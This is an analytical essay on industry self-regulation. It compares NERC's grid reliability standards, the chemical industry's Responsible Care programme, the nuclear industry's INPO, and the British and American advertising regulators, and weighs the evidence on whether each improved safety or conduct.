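| FirstEnergy | Did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line |
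| FirstEnergy | Did not warn neighbouring systems of the emergency |
| FirstEnergy | Did not use its software for assessing the state of the grid |
| FirstEnergy | Lacked monitoring equipment that would alert operators to important changes |
| MISO | Did not tell other regional coordinators about potential problems |
| MISO | Used out-of-date readings to make real-time decisions |
| MISO and PJM | Had no joint procedure for problems near their common boundary |

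The task force also criticised the rules themselves. Trees had disabled all three main lines, yet NERC had no specific standard on tree trimming. The rule on joint procedures was so vague that investigators could not say exactly how MISO and PJM had broken it. Audits were irregular and incomplete, and a utility that failed an audit did not have to fix anything. The task force blamed the industry at least as much as NERC for these weaknesses, because NERC's members drafted the standards and voted on them.

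Its top recommendation was to make compliance mandatory, "with substantial penalties for non-compliance". In a letter that Cantwell read to the Senate (*Stand-Alone Reliability*, 2004), NERC's president, Michehl Gent, wrote that if Congress had passed the law when it was first proposed, "the blackout would not have occurred".

The evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, and Gent led the organisation that stood to gain the new powers. The task force said only that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented the blackout from starting. Fines for breaking the existing rules would not have applied directly to FirstEnergy's tree-trimming, and operators who don't know they are in an emergency can't respond to the threat of a fine. Penalties could still have given the company a reason to buy better monitoring equipment and train its staff years earlier. Ontario had made NERC's rules enforceable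 in May 2002 but lost power anyway, because the failure began in Ohio, where the rules were still voluntary.

Even a disaster of this size did not produce a law quickly. In March 2004, Senator Cantwell of Washington state was still asking colleagues to separate the reliability provisions from a broad energy bill, which faced opposition over unrelated matters, including legal protection for the makers of a petrol additive.

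### From policies to federal standards

NERC prepared for the law before it passed. In November 2004 it rewrote its operating policies, planning standards and compliance requirements as 90 measurable standards, called "Version 0". They took effect in April 2005 but were still voluntary.

On August 8, 2005, the Energy Policy Act added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Congress took the text almost word for word from the version NERC and its allies had agreed on in 1999. Section 215 required the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which until then had mainly regulated electricity prices and markets, to certify one "electric reliability organization" to write and enforce standards. The organization must be independent of the companies it regulates but also give them fair representation, and these two requirements are in tension. FERC certified NERC on July 20, 2006.

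By then NERC had started submitting its standards for approval, and it eventually submitted 107. In March 2007 FERC approved 83 of them and held back the other 24 until NERC supplied more information. It also ordered changes to 56 of the 83. The approved standards became enforceable on June 18, 2007, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. Inflation adjustments had raised FERC's own maximum penalty to $1,584,648 by 2025.

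FERC cannot write a standard. This is a real difference from the SEC, which can amend FINRA's rules itself. Under section 215, FERC can do three things:

- Approve a standard if it is "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest". FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, but not on questions of competition.
- Return a standard to NERC for more work, if FERC disapproves of any part of it.
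- Order NERC to submit a new or revised standard on a specific problem. FERC sets the deadline, and NERC chooses the wording and may propose a different solution if it works equally well.

FERC seldom sends a standard back to NERC, because that would leave the old rule, or no rule, in force. It usually approves the standard while ordering NERC to improve it. Between January 2007 and March 2016, it issued 819 such instructions. No standard may require anyone to build power plants or transmission lines, even if a shortage of them threatens the grid.

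### Slow rules and heavy paperwork

Companies still vote on the standards they must obey, and a standard normally needs a two-thirds majority to pass. In 2007 NERC estimated that most standards would take 12 months to develop, but the average was nearly 22. After three years it had dealt with only about 15% of the changes FERC ordered in 2007. Companies complained that FERC was dictating the rules and that their engineers had no time for their ordinary work.

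FERC worried that members could use their votes to block an order indefinitely, so in 2010 it told NERC to change its procedures. Since 2011, NERC's board has been able to step in when the ordinary process doesn't produce a standard that FERC has ordered. The board first used this power in 2024. FERC had ordered new standards for solar farms, wind farms and batteries, some of which disconnect during minor disturbances that other power plants stay connected through. After companies voted down one of the drafts several times, the board stepped in, NERC held a technical conference, and a revised draft passed an ordinary vote in time for the deadline.

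Macey, Welton and Wiseman argue in *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (2025) that the problem is not only procedural. They say a grid running mainly on wind and solar power needs new approaches to reliability, which NERC is not adequately adopting. First and Faugust, lawyers at FERC, are less critical of the system their agency oversees, but they also report that FERC has repeatedly had to intervene because NERC was moving too slowly.

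NERC delegates most enforcement to six regional bodies, which audit companies and receive their self-reported violations. NERC must notify FERC of each penalty, and FERC has 30 days to review it. Companies reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008. At first, even a trivial violation with no fine required a settlement agreement, a second document restating the agreement, the original evidence and proof of repairs. A backlog built up, and in October 2009 NERC asked FERC to approve 564 penalties for older, mostly minor violations in a single filing. Of these, 541 carried no fine and the other 23 totaled $91,000, for an average of about $160 across all 564.

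Serious cases can cost far more. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout that began after an engineer disabled protective equipment without telling the control centre. For minor violations, NERC gradually replaced long files with short spreadsheet entries. FERC accepted this change. However, it refused in 2017 to let NERC stop publishing minor violations that companies had logged themselves, and in 2022 it rejected further cuts to reporting and audits.

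### Has the grid become more reliable?

Tree-trimming is the best evidence that the standards work. NERC now has a mandatory standard on it, and between 2005 and 2025 no contact with a tree set off a cascade. The worst tree contact, in 2007, cut off about 40,000 customers. It is less clear that operators' awareness of their own systems has improved. Investigators found it lacking in Ohio, and again in the 2008 Florida blackout and a 2011 blackout in Arizona and southern California.

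NERC's record on cold weather is much worse. Frozen equipment disrupted power supplies in the Southwest in 2011, and NERC began work on a mandatory standard. It dropped the project after one of its committees ranked extreme weather a low priority and judged voluntary guidelines sufficient. First and Faugust call dropping it perhaps one of NERC's "most regrettable missteps". A later survey found that a third of the power plant owners and operators who responded still had no provisions for winter as of 2019. NERC resumed work on a standard after another cold spell in 2018, but had not finished when a winter storm hit Texas and neighbouring states in February 2021. Grid operators had to make the largest deliberate power cuts in American history, and hundreds of people died. NERC submitted its first cold-weather standards that June.

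NERC had the legal power to make a rule but chose to rely on advice, and it acted only after disasters, much as Congress had done before 2005. FERC shares the blame because it could have ordered a standard at any time after 2011.

Comparing the grid before and after 2007 cannot show how much the law achieved. First and Faugust say that cascades from the old causes may be rare because of the standards or because of "sheer luck". A rough calculation shows that luck is plausible. Blackouts that hit 30 million people or more occurred in 1965 and 2003, a rate of about one every 20 years. If such events strike at random and the law had changed nothing, the chance of seeing none between mid-2007 and mid-2025 would be about 40%.

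Smaller failures are more common, but it is hard to tell how enforceable standards affected them because much else changed at the same time. NERC ordered extra emergency training and better monitoring tools in February 2004, more than three years before anyone could be fined for ignoring a standard. The embarrassment of the 2003 blackout would probably have made utilities more careful for a while anyway. Meanwhile, wind power, solar power and extreme weather brought new risks, which could hide an improvement in how companies handle the old ones.

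Counts of violations don't help much either. NERC has no comparable count from the voluntary years, and a rise can reflect worse conduct, more rules or more honest reporting. In 2014 FERC found it "difficult to gauge" how much NERC's streamlined handling of minor violations directly benefited reliability. Ten years later, FERC was still asking NERC for a full set of measures of NERC's performance.

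## Chemical and nuclear plants

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Each accident led American companies in the same industry to set up a safety programme. Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, and chemical manufacturers launched Responsible Care in 1989.

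Both industries already had public regulators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected reactors, and Congress had passed the major environmental statutes by 1980, as Nash notes in *Industry Codes of Practice*. Both programmes were meant to go beyond the law, so they are a better test of whether companies enforce their own rules than of whether such rules become law. The industry rules that came closest to becoming law were those on training at nuclear plants. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the agency accepts that the industry's accrediting board upholds standards that meet the NRC's 1993 training rule.

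### What Responsible Care required

The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices in areas such as emergency planning, pollution and worker safety.

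These rules prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices.

Checks were weak too. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published their study.

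### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, using the emissions the plants reported to the EPA from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They calculated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that level. Without this step, a company could look dirty merely because it was large or made a product that is inherently dirty to manufacture.

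The sample included 130 Responsible Care members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They were a small minority of companies but owned about a third of the plants. Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, and therefore had the most to lose from the industry's poor reputation. They also emitted more than comparable companies and worked in dirtier parts of the industry.

After 1990, members improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for each company's fixed characteristics, but that test relies only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They reasonably conclude that the programme probably did not speed up members' progress, and they are more cautious about whether the programme slowed it.

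Moral hazard, a slackening of effort after joining, fits King and Lenox's results better than adverse selection does. King and Lenox attribute the members' dirtiness partly to adverse selection, but their evidence for this is fairly weak. Most of the first participants did not choose Responsible Care separately, because they were already in the trade association when it adopted the code. King and Lenox also did not find that especially dirty companies rushed to join afterwards.

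Companies that join a programme may also differ from others in ways that affect their later emissions. Some might join for help because they find pollution hard to cut, which would make the programme look worse than it is. Others might already be planning to clean up and join for the publicity, which would make it look better. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by using the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants.

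The study uses Dow Chemical as an example. Suppose local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow more willing to join Responsible Care. Dow's plant in Louisiana then enters the programme too, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. The study used differences in membership that come from a company's other plants to estimate how membership itself affects a plant's pollution. For companies with only one plant, it used other predictors of membership, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

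The final version of their study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase would cancel more than three years of that decline.

The method relies on events in New Jersey affecting Louisiana only through membership. That assumption could fail if, for instance, a company under pressure in one state moved its dirtiest work to another, which would make membership look harmful. The size of the estimate also changed between versions. An earlier version found no average effect in most of its tests and a 7–9% increase in air pollution per employee in a few. But neither version, nor King and Lenox, found that Responsible Care reduced its members' emissions.

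### Accidents and share prices

The same two economists reached a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership cut accidents by 69.3%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. Because companies choose whether to join, the economists based their estimate on regulatory pressure over pollution, which makes a company more likely to join but should not directly affect accidents.

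The true effect may be much smaller. Matching members with similar non-members instead gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Pressure over pollution might also lead a company to replace old valves and pipes, which would prevent accidents whether or not it joined. Still, both methods show a reduction in accidents, and even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

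This counts against the view that a code without penalties does nothing. One possible explanation is that accidents and routine emissions harm different people. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own workers, so the company has reason to follow advice on preventing one even if nobody enforces it. Routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Similarly, the exchanges had good rules on defaults but poor ones on cornering the market.

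Responsible Care also seems to have protected the industry's share prices. Barnett and King found that after the programme began, an accident at one company did less harm to the share prices of others, particularly when the company was a member. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, all of which injured or killed someone, and tracked the shares of other companies with chemical operations (735 in the full sample) over the days after each one. They excluded Bhopal because it was too extreme.

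Investors might have become less nervous partly because Bhopal was receding into the past. If the programme did cause the change, it may have done so by reassuring people. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Andrew King, who co-wrote both the emissions study and the share-price study, warns in the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* that self-regulation may gain "undue credence" with the public and with regulators. Still, if Responsible Care did make accidents rarer, investors had some reason to worry less, but the emissions data give neighbours no similar reason to take comfort from the programme.

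### Adding auditors

The association gradually tightened its supervision. In 1994 it offered members an optional review by teams of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community. From 1996 it gave a committee of its board the names of members that were making slow progress, and in 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the list among them. Some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. About half of the members had been reviewed by July 2000, but Nash explains that reviewers checked whether a company had, for example, a plan for transport accidents, not whether the plan worked. Each company owned its report and decided who could read it.

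From 2005 every member had to be certified by a third party. Many critics of the original programme had called for this, but it seems to have made little difference. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically detectable effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found no statistically detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

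This kind of result can't rule out a small benefit, especially for accidents, which are rare. But it suggests that adding an auditor to a programme with vague targets is not enough. If the rules require a management system, an auditor can certify the system while emissions stay the same.

### How INPO works

Every company with a licence to run or build a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, which has 22 members, a budget of about $110 million and a staff of about 375. Roughly a third of its technical staff are on loan from the industry. Chief executives of member companies sit on its board, so it isn't independent in the way a public agency is, although it has an advisory council of outsiders.

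INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. A team visits each plant about every two years, and full-scale reviews use 18 to 25 specialists, some from other utilities. They observe work around the plant, including refuelling where possible, and watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies. They compare what they see with standards that the industry helps INPO write and that often exceed federal requirements.

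The team leader then gives the results to the utility's chief executive, with a score from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced safety margin). INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) traces the scores to a 1983 workshop where INPO gave chief executives a set of indicators for each of their plants. Giving the scores to the chief executive matters because a plant manager may be tempted to explain problems away, while a chief executive can replace the manager or pay for repairs.

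A bad evaluation can also cost money. INPO gives its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which uses them to look for problems that could affect a plant's insurability. Wallace (2011) confirms in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* that a plant's rating affects both its premium and its coverage.

If a company doesn't fix a serious problem, INPO escalates in steps. INPO's chief executive speaks to the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the company's board of directors. The last step is to suspend the company's membership. As of 2007 INPO had never done this, but it expected suspension to limit a company's ability to get insurance. Wallace, a former nuclear executive, recalls that some members challenged INPO during its first five years, until a review by senior executives gave it more authority. He adds that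 pressure from INPO can lead to plant shutdowns and changes of leadership.

The NRC backs up INPO's oversight. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it first tells the utility, which is supposed to report the breach itself. If the utility doesn't, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice chosen to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Members therefore knew that INPO could carry out the threat of disclosure, though it seldom needed to.

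| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | A small minority of chemical companies, with about a third of the plants | Every company with a reactor licence |
| Standards | Required practices; each company sets its own targets | Detailed performance standards for the whole industry |
| Checks | Self-assessment, with an optional outside review from 1994 | Visits by INPO staff and specialists from other utilities |
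| Penalties | Expulsion possible but not used | Pressure on executives and boards, insurance costs, possible suspension |
| Link to the regulator | No duty to report members | Must ensure that breaches of federal rules reach the NRC |

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American reactors run better than they did in the early 1980s. A typical plant then produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, and it had six automatic emergency shutdowns, or scrams, a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic scrams in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had both fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. At the end of 2024, the median on a closely related measure of output was above 93%, although scrams had risen in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years.

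All these figures come from INPO, and they do not show how the plants would have performed without it. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so they cannot make the same comparison here. Other changes after Three Mile Island could also have improved performance. The accident frightened utilities and prompted a presidential commission, and the NRC demanded many changes of its own. Operators gained experience with reactors that had been fairly new in 1979, and some of the weaker plants later closed, which would improve the average even if the remaining plants did not improve.

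Utilities also had financial reasons to improve. Jeff Place, an INPO vice president, told E&E News that recovering from even a simple scram costs about $10 million (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). Deregulation of parts of the electricity market may have made such losses harder to pass on to customers.

High output is also an unreliable measure of safety, because a reactor shuts down less often both when it is well maintained and when its owner puts off inspections. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten deep into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Years of INPO evaluations and NRC inspections had not prevented the damage. INPO later blamed shortcomings in the plant's safety culture and called the event a defining moment for the industry.

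The accident record is encouraging but thin. Wallace counts about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) of American operation before Three Mile Island. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,500 more without another accident of that kind. If the risk had stayed constant, the chance that the only such accident would fall within the first 400 reactor-years would be about 8%. So the risk probably fell, but the calculation doesn't show how much of the decline was due to INPO, the NRC or the utilities.

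### The cost of confidentiality

INPO keeps its evaluations of individual plants secret. Members may not share them with outsiders, and they try to keep them out of lawsuits. INPO argues that employees speak frankly because they trust it to use the information privately and constructively. This is plausible, since an engineer who expects to be quoted in a newspaper or in court will probably say less.

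INPO gets this frankness by keeping its scores secret, so the public has to take its word. People who live near a reactor can't find out whether it scored 1 or 4, and researchers can't check whether low scores lead to repairs. By contrast, chemical plants' emissions are public, which allowed independent economists to discover that Responsible Care members were not improving faster than other companies.

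Some arrangements reduce the problem. The insurer sees the reports, and the NRC receives some of INPO's data and may observe certain evaluations if the utility agrees. INPO said in 2007 that it encouraged plants to let the NRC read their results. The insurer and the NRC can act on poor results, but neither can give the public a full account of how well INPO does its job.

### Explaining the contrast

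The usual explanation is that INPO had real penalties, few members, and a strong regulator behind it, and that one nuclear company's accident hurt the whole industry. King and Lenox point to most of these differences. They are all real, but some explain more than others, and part of the contrast comes from measurement.

People usually judge INPO by comparing the nuclear industry before and after its founding, while economists judge Responsible Care by comparing members with non-members. A before-and-after comparison would make Responsible Care look successful too, because the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. If a few utilities had stayed out of INPO, they might also have improved quickly after Three Mile Island. The evidence that INPO did better is therefore weaker than the two programs' reputations suggest, though INPO's inspections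 and penalties were tougher.

Shared exposure to accidents explains why both industries acted, but not why they acted differently. Barnett and King recount that INPO's founding chairman called each licensed operator "a hostage of each other licensee", and executives at Dow and Union Carbide described Bhopal in much the same way. The threat may have been greater for utilities, which cancelled about 100 planned reactors after Three Mile Island. But a threat to a shared reputation can lead an industry to improve its conduct or its image. The chemical association lobbied and advertised as well as running the code. INPO does neither, partly to protect its credibility.

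A small membership surely helped INPO, because 22 chief executives can know one another and notice who is falling behind, but it doesn't seem to be essential. Chemical distributors, the companies that store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, adopted their own code in 1991. Nash reports that their association ended three memberships in 1995 when companies refused to send their policies to an outside reviewer, and nine more when companies refused on-site audits. The association was not small, since auditors had completed more than 120 checks by April 2000.

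The distributors' trade association could be strict with its members because their suppliers wanted it to be. Manufacturers in Responsible Care were told to check the companies that handled their products, and they could stop doing business with a careless distributor. One audit for all suppliers was also less trouble than a separate audit for each. Nobody seems to have measured whether the audits made distributors safer, but they show that suppliers can give a trade association the power to punish its members.

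The evidence on penalties is mixed. Responsible Care appears to have reduced accidents without them, but it failed to reduce emissions, where members had less to gain. Much of what INPO asks for also makes money for the utility, since a plant with fewer breakdowns sells more electricity. INPO may therefore have succeeded largely because it taught companies to do something profitable, and its penalties may have mattered less than people think.

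That can't be the full explanation, because utilities already wanted their plants to run in 1979 and were not very good at running them. They may have lacked knowledge more than motivation. Ellis (2015), a former INPO chief executive, explains in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why other industries have trouble copying INPO. American reactors used essentially identical technology, and utilities served separate regions, competed little and had few trade secrets to protect. A lesson from one plant was therefore useful at others, and the company that learned it lost nothing by sharing it. Chemical companies, by contrast, make a huge variety of products and often compete directly.

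Two main cases are too few to separate the effect of INPO's penalties from the effect of this unusual openness. The regulator's role is somewhat clearer. Both industries had a regulator, so having one can't explain the difference. But INPO was obliged to make sure the NRC learned of violations, whereas a chemical company could fall behind on Responsible Care without its trade association telling the EPA.

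### Reactor start-ups

Nuclear start-ups are now testing how far INPO depends on those conditions. Camacho reported in April 2026 that several were reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in a Department of Energy pilot programme to get new types of reactor working quickly, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join it as early as 2026. An adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. Deep Fission and Last Energy said only that they might join.

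This does not yet amount to a rejection of INPO. Many new developers have only designs on paper, and INPO's supplier programme differs from the full membership that operators hold. The programme already had 11 companies, and INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with another seven and begun talks with five more. INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, so a company with a much smaller design can reasonably ask which of them apply.

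But the start-ups lack several features that Ellis considered important. They compete with one another for investors and customers, their designs differ, and they have valuable technology to protect. They also did not experience Three Mile Island as a crisis of their own. Each would still benefit from INPO's work to prevent accidents elsewhere, so a start-up that stayed out would be free riding. An accident at one of their reactors could also damage the whole industry.

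The NRC plans to inspect power plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, has defended the change by citing the industry's strong safety culture, and describes INPO's process as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That argument is reasonable for the utilities INPO evaluates, provided the NRC remains strong enough to act when INPO calls on it, but it doesn't apply to companies that don't join INPO. Insurers may eventually persuade those companies to join, because they use INPO's practices as a reference when deciding whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

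## Advertising codes

An advertisement works only if people see it, and anyone who sees it can complain. The advertising industry's two best-known regulators rely on these complaints. British advertisers, agencies and media owners set up the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) in 1962, and their American counterparts set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971. Both deal mainly with false and misleading claims. Various industries have also written codes to limit advertising that may be truthful but does harm, such as beer advertisements that appeal to teenagers, but these codes have a much worse record.

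### The Advertising Standards Authority

The Committees of Advertising Practice (CAP), made up of the industry's trade bodies, write the British codes, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) decides whether advertisements break them. Advertisers fund the system through a voluntary levy of 0.1% of the cost of advertising space, or £1,000 on £1 million of space. A separate board collects the money so that the ASA does not know who has paid. The industry introduced the levy in the mid-1970s, after a minister in the Labour government threatened legislation. ASA and CAP's *Annual Report 2025* describes the search for a new funding model now that the advertising market has changed so much.

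Complaining to the ASA is free. Staff first judge whether the advertisement might break a rule. If the problem looks simple, they ask the advertiser to change or withdraw the advertisement, and close the case if it agrees. Otherwise they investigate formally. The advertiser must produce evidence for its claims, and staff draft a recommendation. The ASA's council, most of whose members come from outside the industry, then makes a ruling, which the ASA publishes. Either side can ask an independent reviewer to look at the ruling again.

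Few complaints get that far. In 2025 the ASA resolved 40,119 complaints, which made up 25,397 cases because people often complain about the same advertisement. These are its own figures, from ASA's *2025 Complaints and Cases in Context*:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Not investigated | 22,220 |
| Investigated informally | 2,794 |
| Formal investigation, complaint upheld at least in part | 279 |
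| Formal investigation, complaint not upheld | 30 |
| Formal investigation, case withdrawn | 74 |

The ASA cannot fine anyone. Its main penalty is bad publicity, and if an advertiser still refuses to comply, CAP can tell media owners to stop carrying the advertisement. Ad Standards' *Annual Report 2024* describes the same method in Ireland, where all the major media owners support the system and agree to decline advertisements that break the code. A newspaper that declines an advertisement loses some revenue, but its rivals won't run it either.

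Media refusal works poorly against claims on a company's own website, because the company publishes them itself. Claims on companies' own sites, apps and social media accounts made up about a third of the ASA's cases in 2025. The ASA can name these companies online, ask search engines to remove their paid links, or refer them to a public authority.

For its first 26 years the ASA had no such authority behind it. Regulations in 1988 allowed a government agency, the Office of Fair Trading, to seek a court order against a misleading advertisement. Local trading standards officers later took over much of this role. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has also been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers. For television and radio, the backstop is Ofcom, the broadcasting regulator, which handed daily supervision of broadcast advertising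 to the ASA in 2004. A broadcaster that ignores an ASA ruling puts its licence at risk.

The ASA reports that it enforced 97% of its formal investigations in the first half of 2025, up from 92% a year earlier (ASA and CAP, *Mid-year report 2025*). It has also shifted resources from handling complaints to looking for problems itself. Complaints took up 67% of its regulatory resources in 2012 and 38% by the end of 2025, while the share spent on its own searches rose from 5% to 45%. During 2025, an AI system scanned nearly 60 million online advertisements.

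Advertisers changed or withdrew 22,383 advertisements in 2025 because of the ASA's work. Complaints led to action in only about 3,000 cases, so the ASA's own monitoring probably accounts for most of the total. The 2024 total was 33,903, according to Gordons' *ASA and CAP have Published their Annual Report* (2025). One sweep against a common type of advertisement can add thousands, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that advertisers behaved better or that the ASA did less.

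### The National Advertising Division

The National Advertising Division (NAD) is part of BBB National Programs, a non-profit that says the industry formed NAD in response to calls for government regulation. Companies pay a fee to file complaints about competitors. The rulebook, BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), sets the fee for a standard case at $10,000 to $48,000, depending on the complaining company's revenue, with a 20% discount for the organisation's partners.

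The advertiser has 15 business days to answer a complaint with evidence. Each side then gets one more submission, and NAD decides within 20 business days of the last submission or meeting. If NAD recommends changes, the advertiser has five business days to say whether it will comply or appeal. A panel of the National Advertising Review Board hears appeals. It normally has three members from advertisers, one from an agency and one from outside the industry. Nobody whose employer competes with the product in question may serve on the panel.

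NAD can't fine anyone either. If an advertiser refuses to take part or comply, NAD refers the case to a government agency, usually the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). If the advertiser doesn't respond at all, NAD can also notify the media that ran the advertisement. The FTC has had power over deceptive advertising since 1938, so NAD had a legal backstop from the start.

A dispute over flea and tick treatment went through all these stages. Merck advertised a single injection as a full year of protection for dogs, although the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved it for only eight months against one species of tick. Its competitor Elanco complained, and NAD recommended that Merck either drop the claim or include the eight-month limit in it. Merck appealed, arguing that its advertising was accurate and met the FDA's requirements. Mondaq's *Ticked Off NARB Refers Advertisers Full Year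 Protection Claims to Regulators* reports that the case ended with a referral to regulators.

NAD closed 143 cases in 2025, according to its own figures in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026). It ruled on the merits in 92 of them, and in 86 of those it recommended that the advertiser change or drop at least some claims. It referred 12 cases to government, four of them because an advertiser had not followed an earlier decision. Appeal panels upheld NAD in all eight cases they heard, so having a majority of industry members does not seem to have made them lenient. Checks on whether advertisers had complied with earlier decisions made up about 20% of NAD's work in roughly the first half of 2026, as lawyers relayed in BakerHostetler's *NAD Trips and Tricks 2026* (2026).

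A referral is only a request, and the FTC decides whether to act on it. BBB National Programs says that the FTC gives these cases priority and that advertisers who at first refuse to take part often return to the process. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, reports that the FTC's head of consumer protection, Christopher Mufarrige, promised to keep accepting referrals. NAD depends on that promise, because without the FTC an advertiser that refused to cooperate would risk little more than a critical press release.

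### Rivals as inspectors

Competitors brought 106 of NAD's 143 cases in 2025, and consumers brought none. Competitors find the offenders and pay for the hearings, which solves two problems that trouble other self-regulators. A mouthwash maker losing sales to a false claim can easily justify a $48,000 fee. Consumers also benefit, even though nobody is acting on their behalf.

Nobody in the industry has the same reason to object to an advertisement that sells too much beer to teenagers, because a brewer that forced a rival to withdraw one would have to give up similar advertisements itself. The commodity exchanges had the same difficulty with attempts to corner a market.

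Canadian codes on drug promotion fit this pattern. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* reports just 47 complaints in ten years, 40 of them from competitors, and concludes that such codes mainly keep competition fair between companies. That seems right, but fair competition does not fully protect the public. If every company in a market makes the same exaggerated claim, none gains by challenging it. NAD therefore has good reason to open some cases itself, as it did with 34 of the cases it closed in 2025.

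### Cigarettes

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer, and the FTC soon proposed requiring health warnings in cigarette advertisements. That April the tobacco companies announced their own advertising code, which banned unproven health claims and advertising aimed at people under 21. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, would enforce it with fines of up to $100,000.

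The code was strong on paper, with an outside judge and heavy penalties, but there is no record that Meyner ever fined a company. Members could also leave, as Lorillard did in 1966 and American Tobacco in 1967. In 1965 Congress passed a mild law that required a warning on cigarette packets but barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969. The code was probably only one reason the law was mild, since tobacco had powerful allies in Congress.

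In 1967 a different agency, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, ruled that stations carrying cigarette advertisements must also give free time to messages against smoking. This changed the companies' incentives, and in 1969 they offered to leave television and radio together if Congress protected them from antitrust law. Congress instead banned cigarette advertising on both from January 2, 1971. The ban went far beyond the code, but it also helped the industry, because stations no longer had to balance cigarette advertisements and ran far fewer messages against smoking. Cigarette consumption per adult, which had fallen in the late 1960s, rose for a couple of years.

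*As Long as It Comes off as a Cigarette Ad* notes that tobacco companies still promote voluntary codes in many poorer countries, despite evidence that such codes are largely ineffective.

### Alcohol

American alcohol companies promise not to advertise where people under the legal drinking age make up more than 28.4% of the audience. *Harmful Marketing* says that no independent body oversees this promise and that companies often disregard it. The FTC's occasional checks suggest better compliance. In 2014 the agency reported that about 93% of ad placements had met an earlier limit of 30%, based on data it had ordered the companies to supply.

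The larger weakness is that the limit excludes only programmes whose audience is younger than the country as a whole. People under 21 were about 28.4% of the American population at the 2010 census, so a programme with 10 million viewers may carry beer advertisements even if 2.8 million of them are under 21.

The codes also restrict content, for example by banning advertisements that link drinking with social success. *Industry self-regulation of alcohol marketing* (Noel, Babor and Robaina, 2016) reviewed 96 publications. Nineteen of the studies tested advertisements against a particular code, and another 25 analysed advertising content more generally. All 44 found material that could harm children or adolescents. These findings don't show how common such material is, because researchers tend to study the brands and media that worry them most. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated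 Alcohol Marketing* reports one small study in which 82% of Facebook advertisements broke at least one guideline, but the study's researchers chose a narrow sample and judged the breaches themselves.

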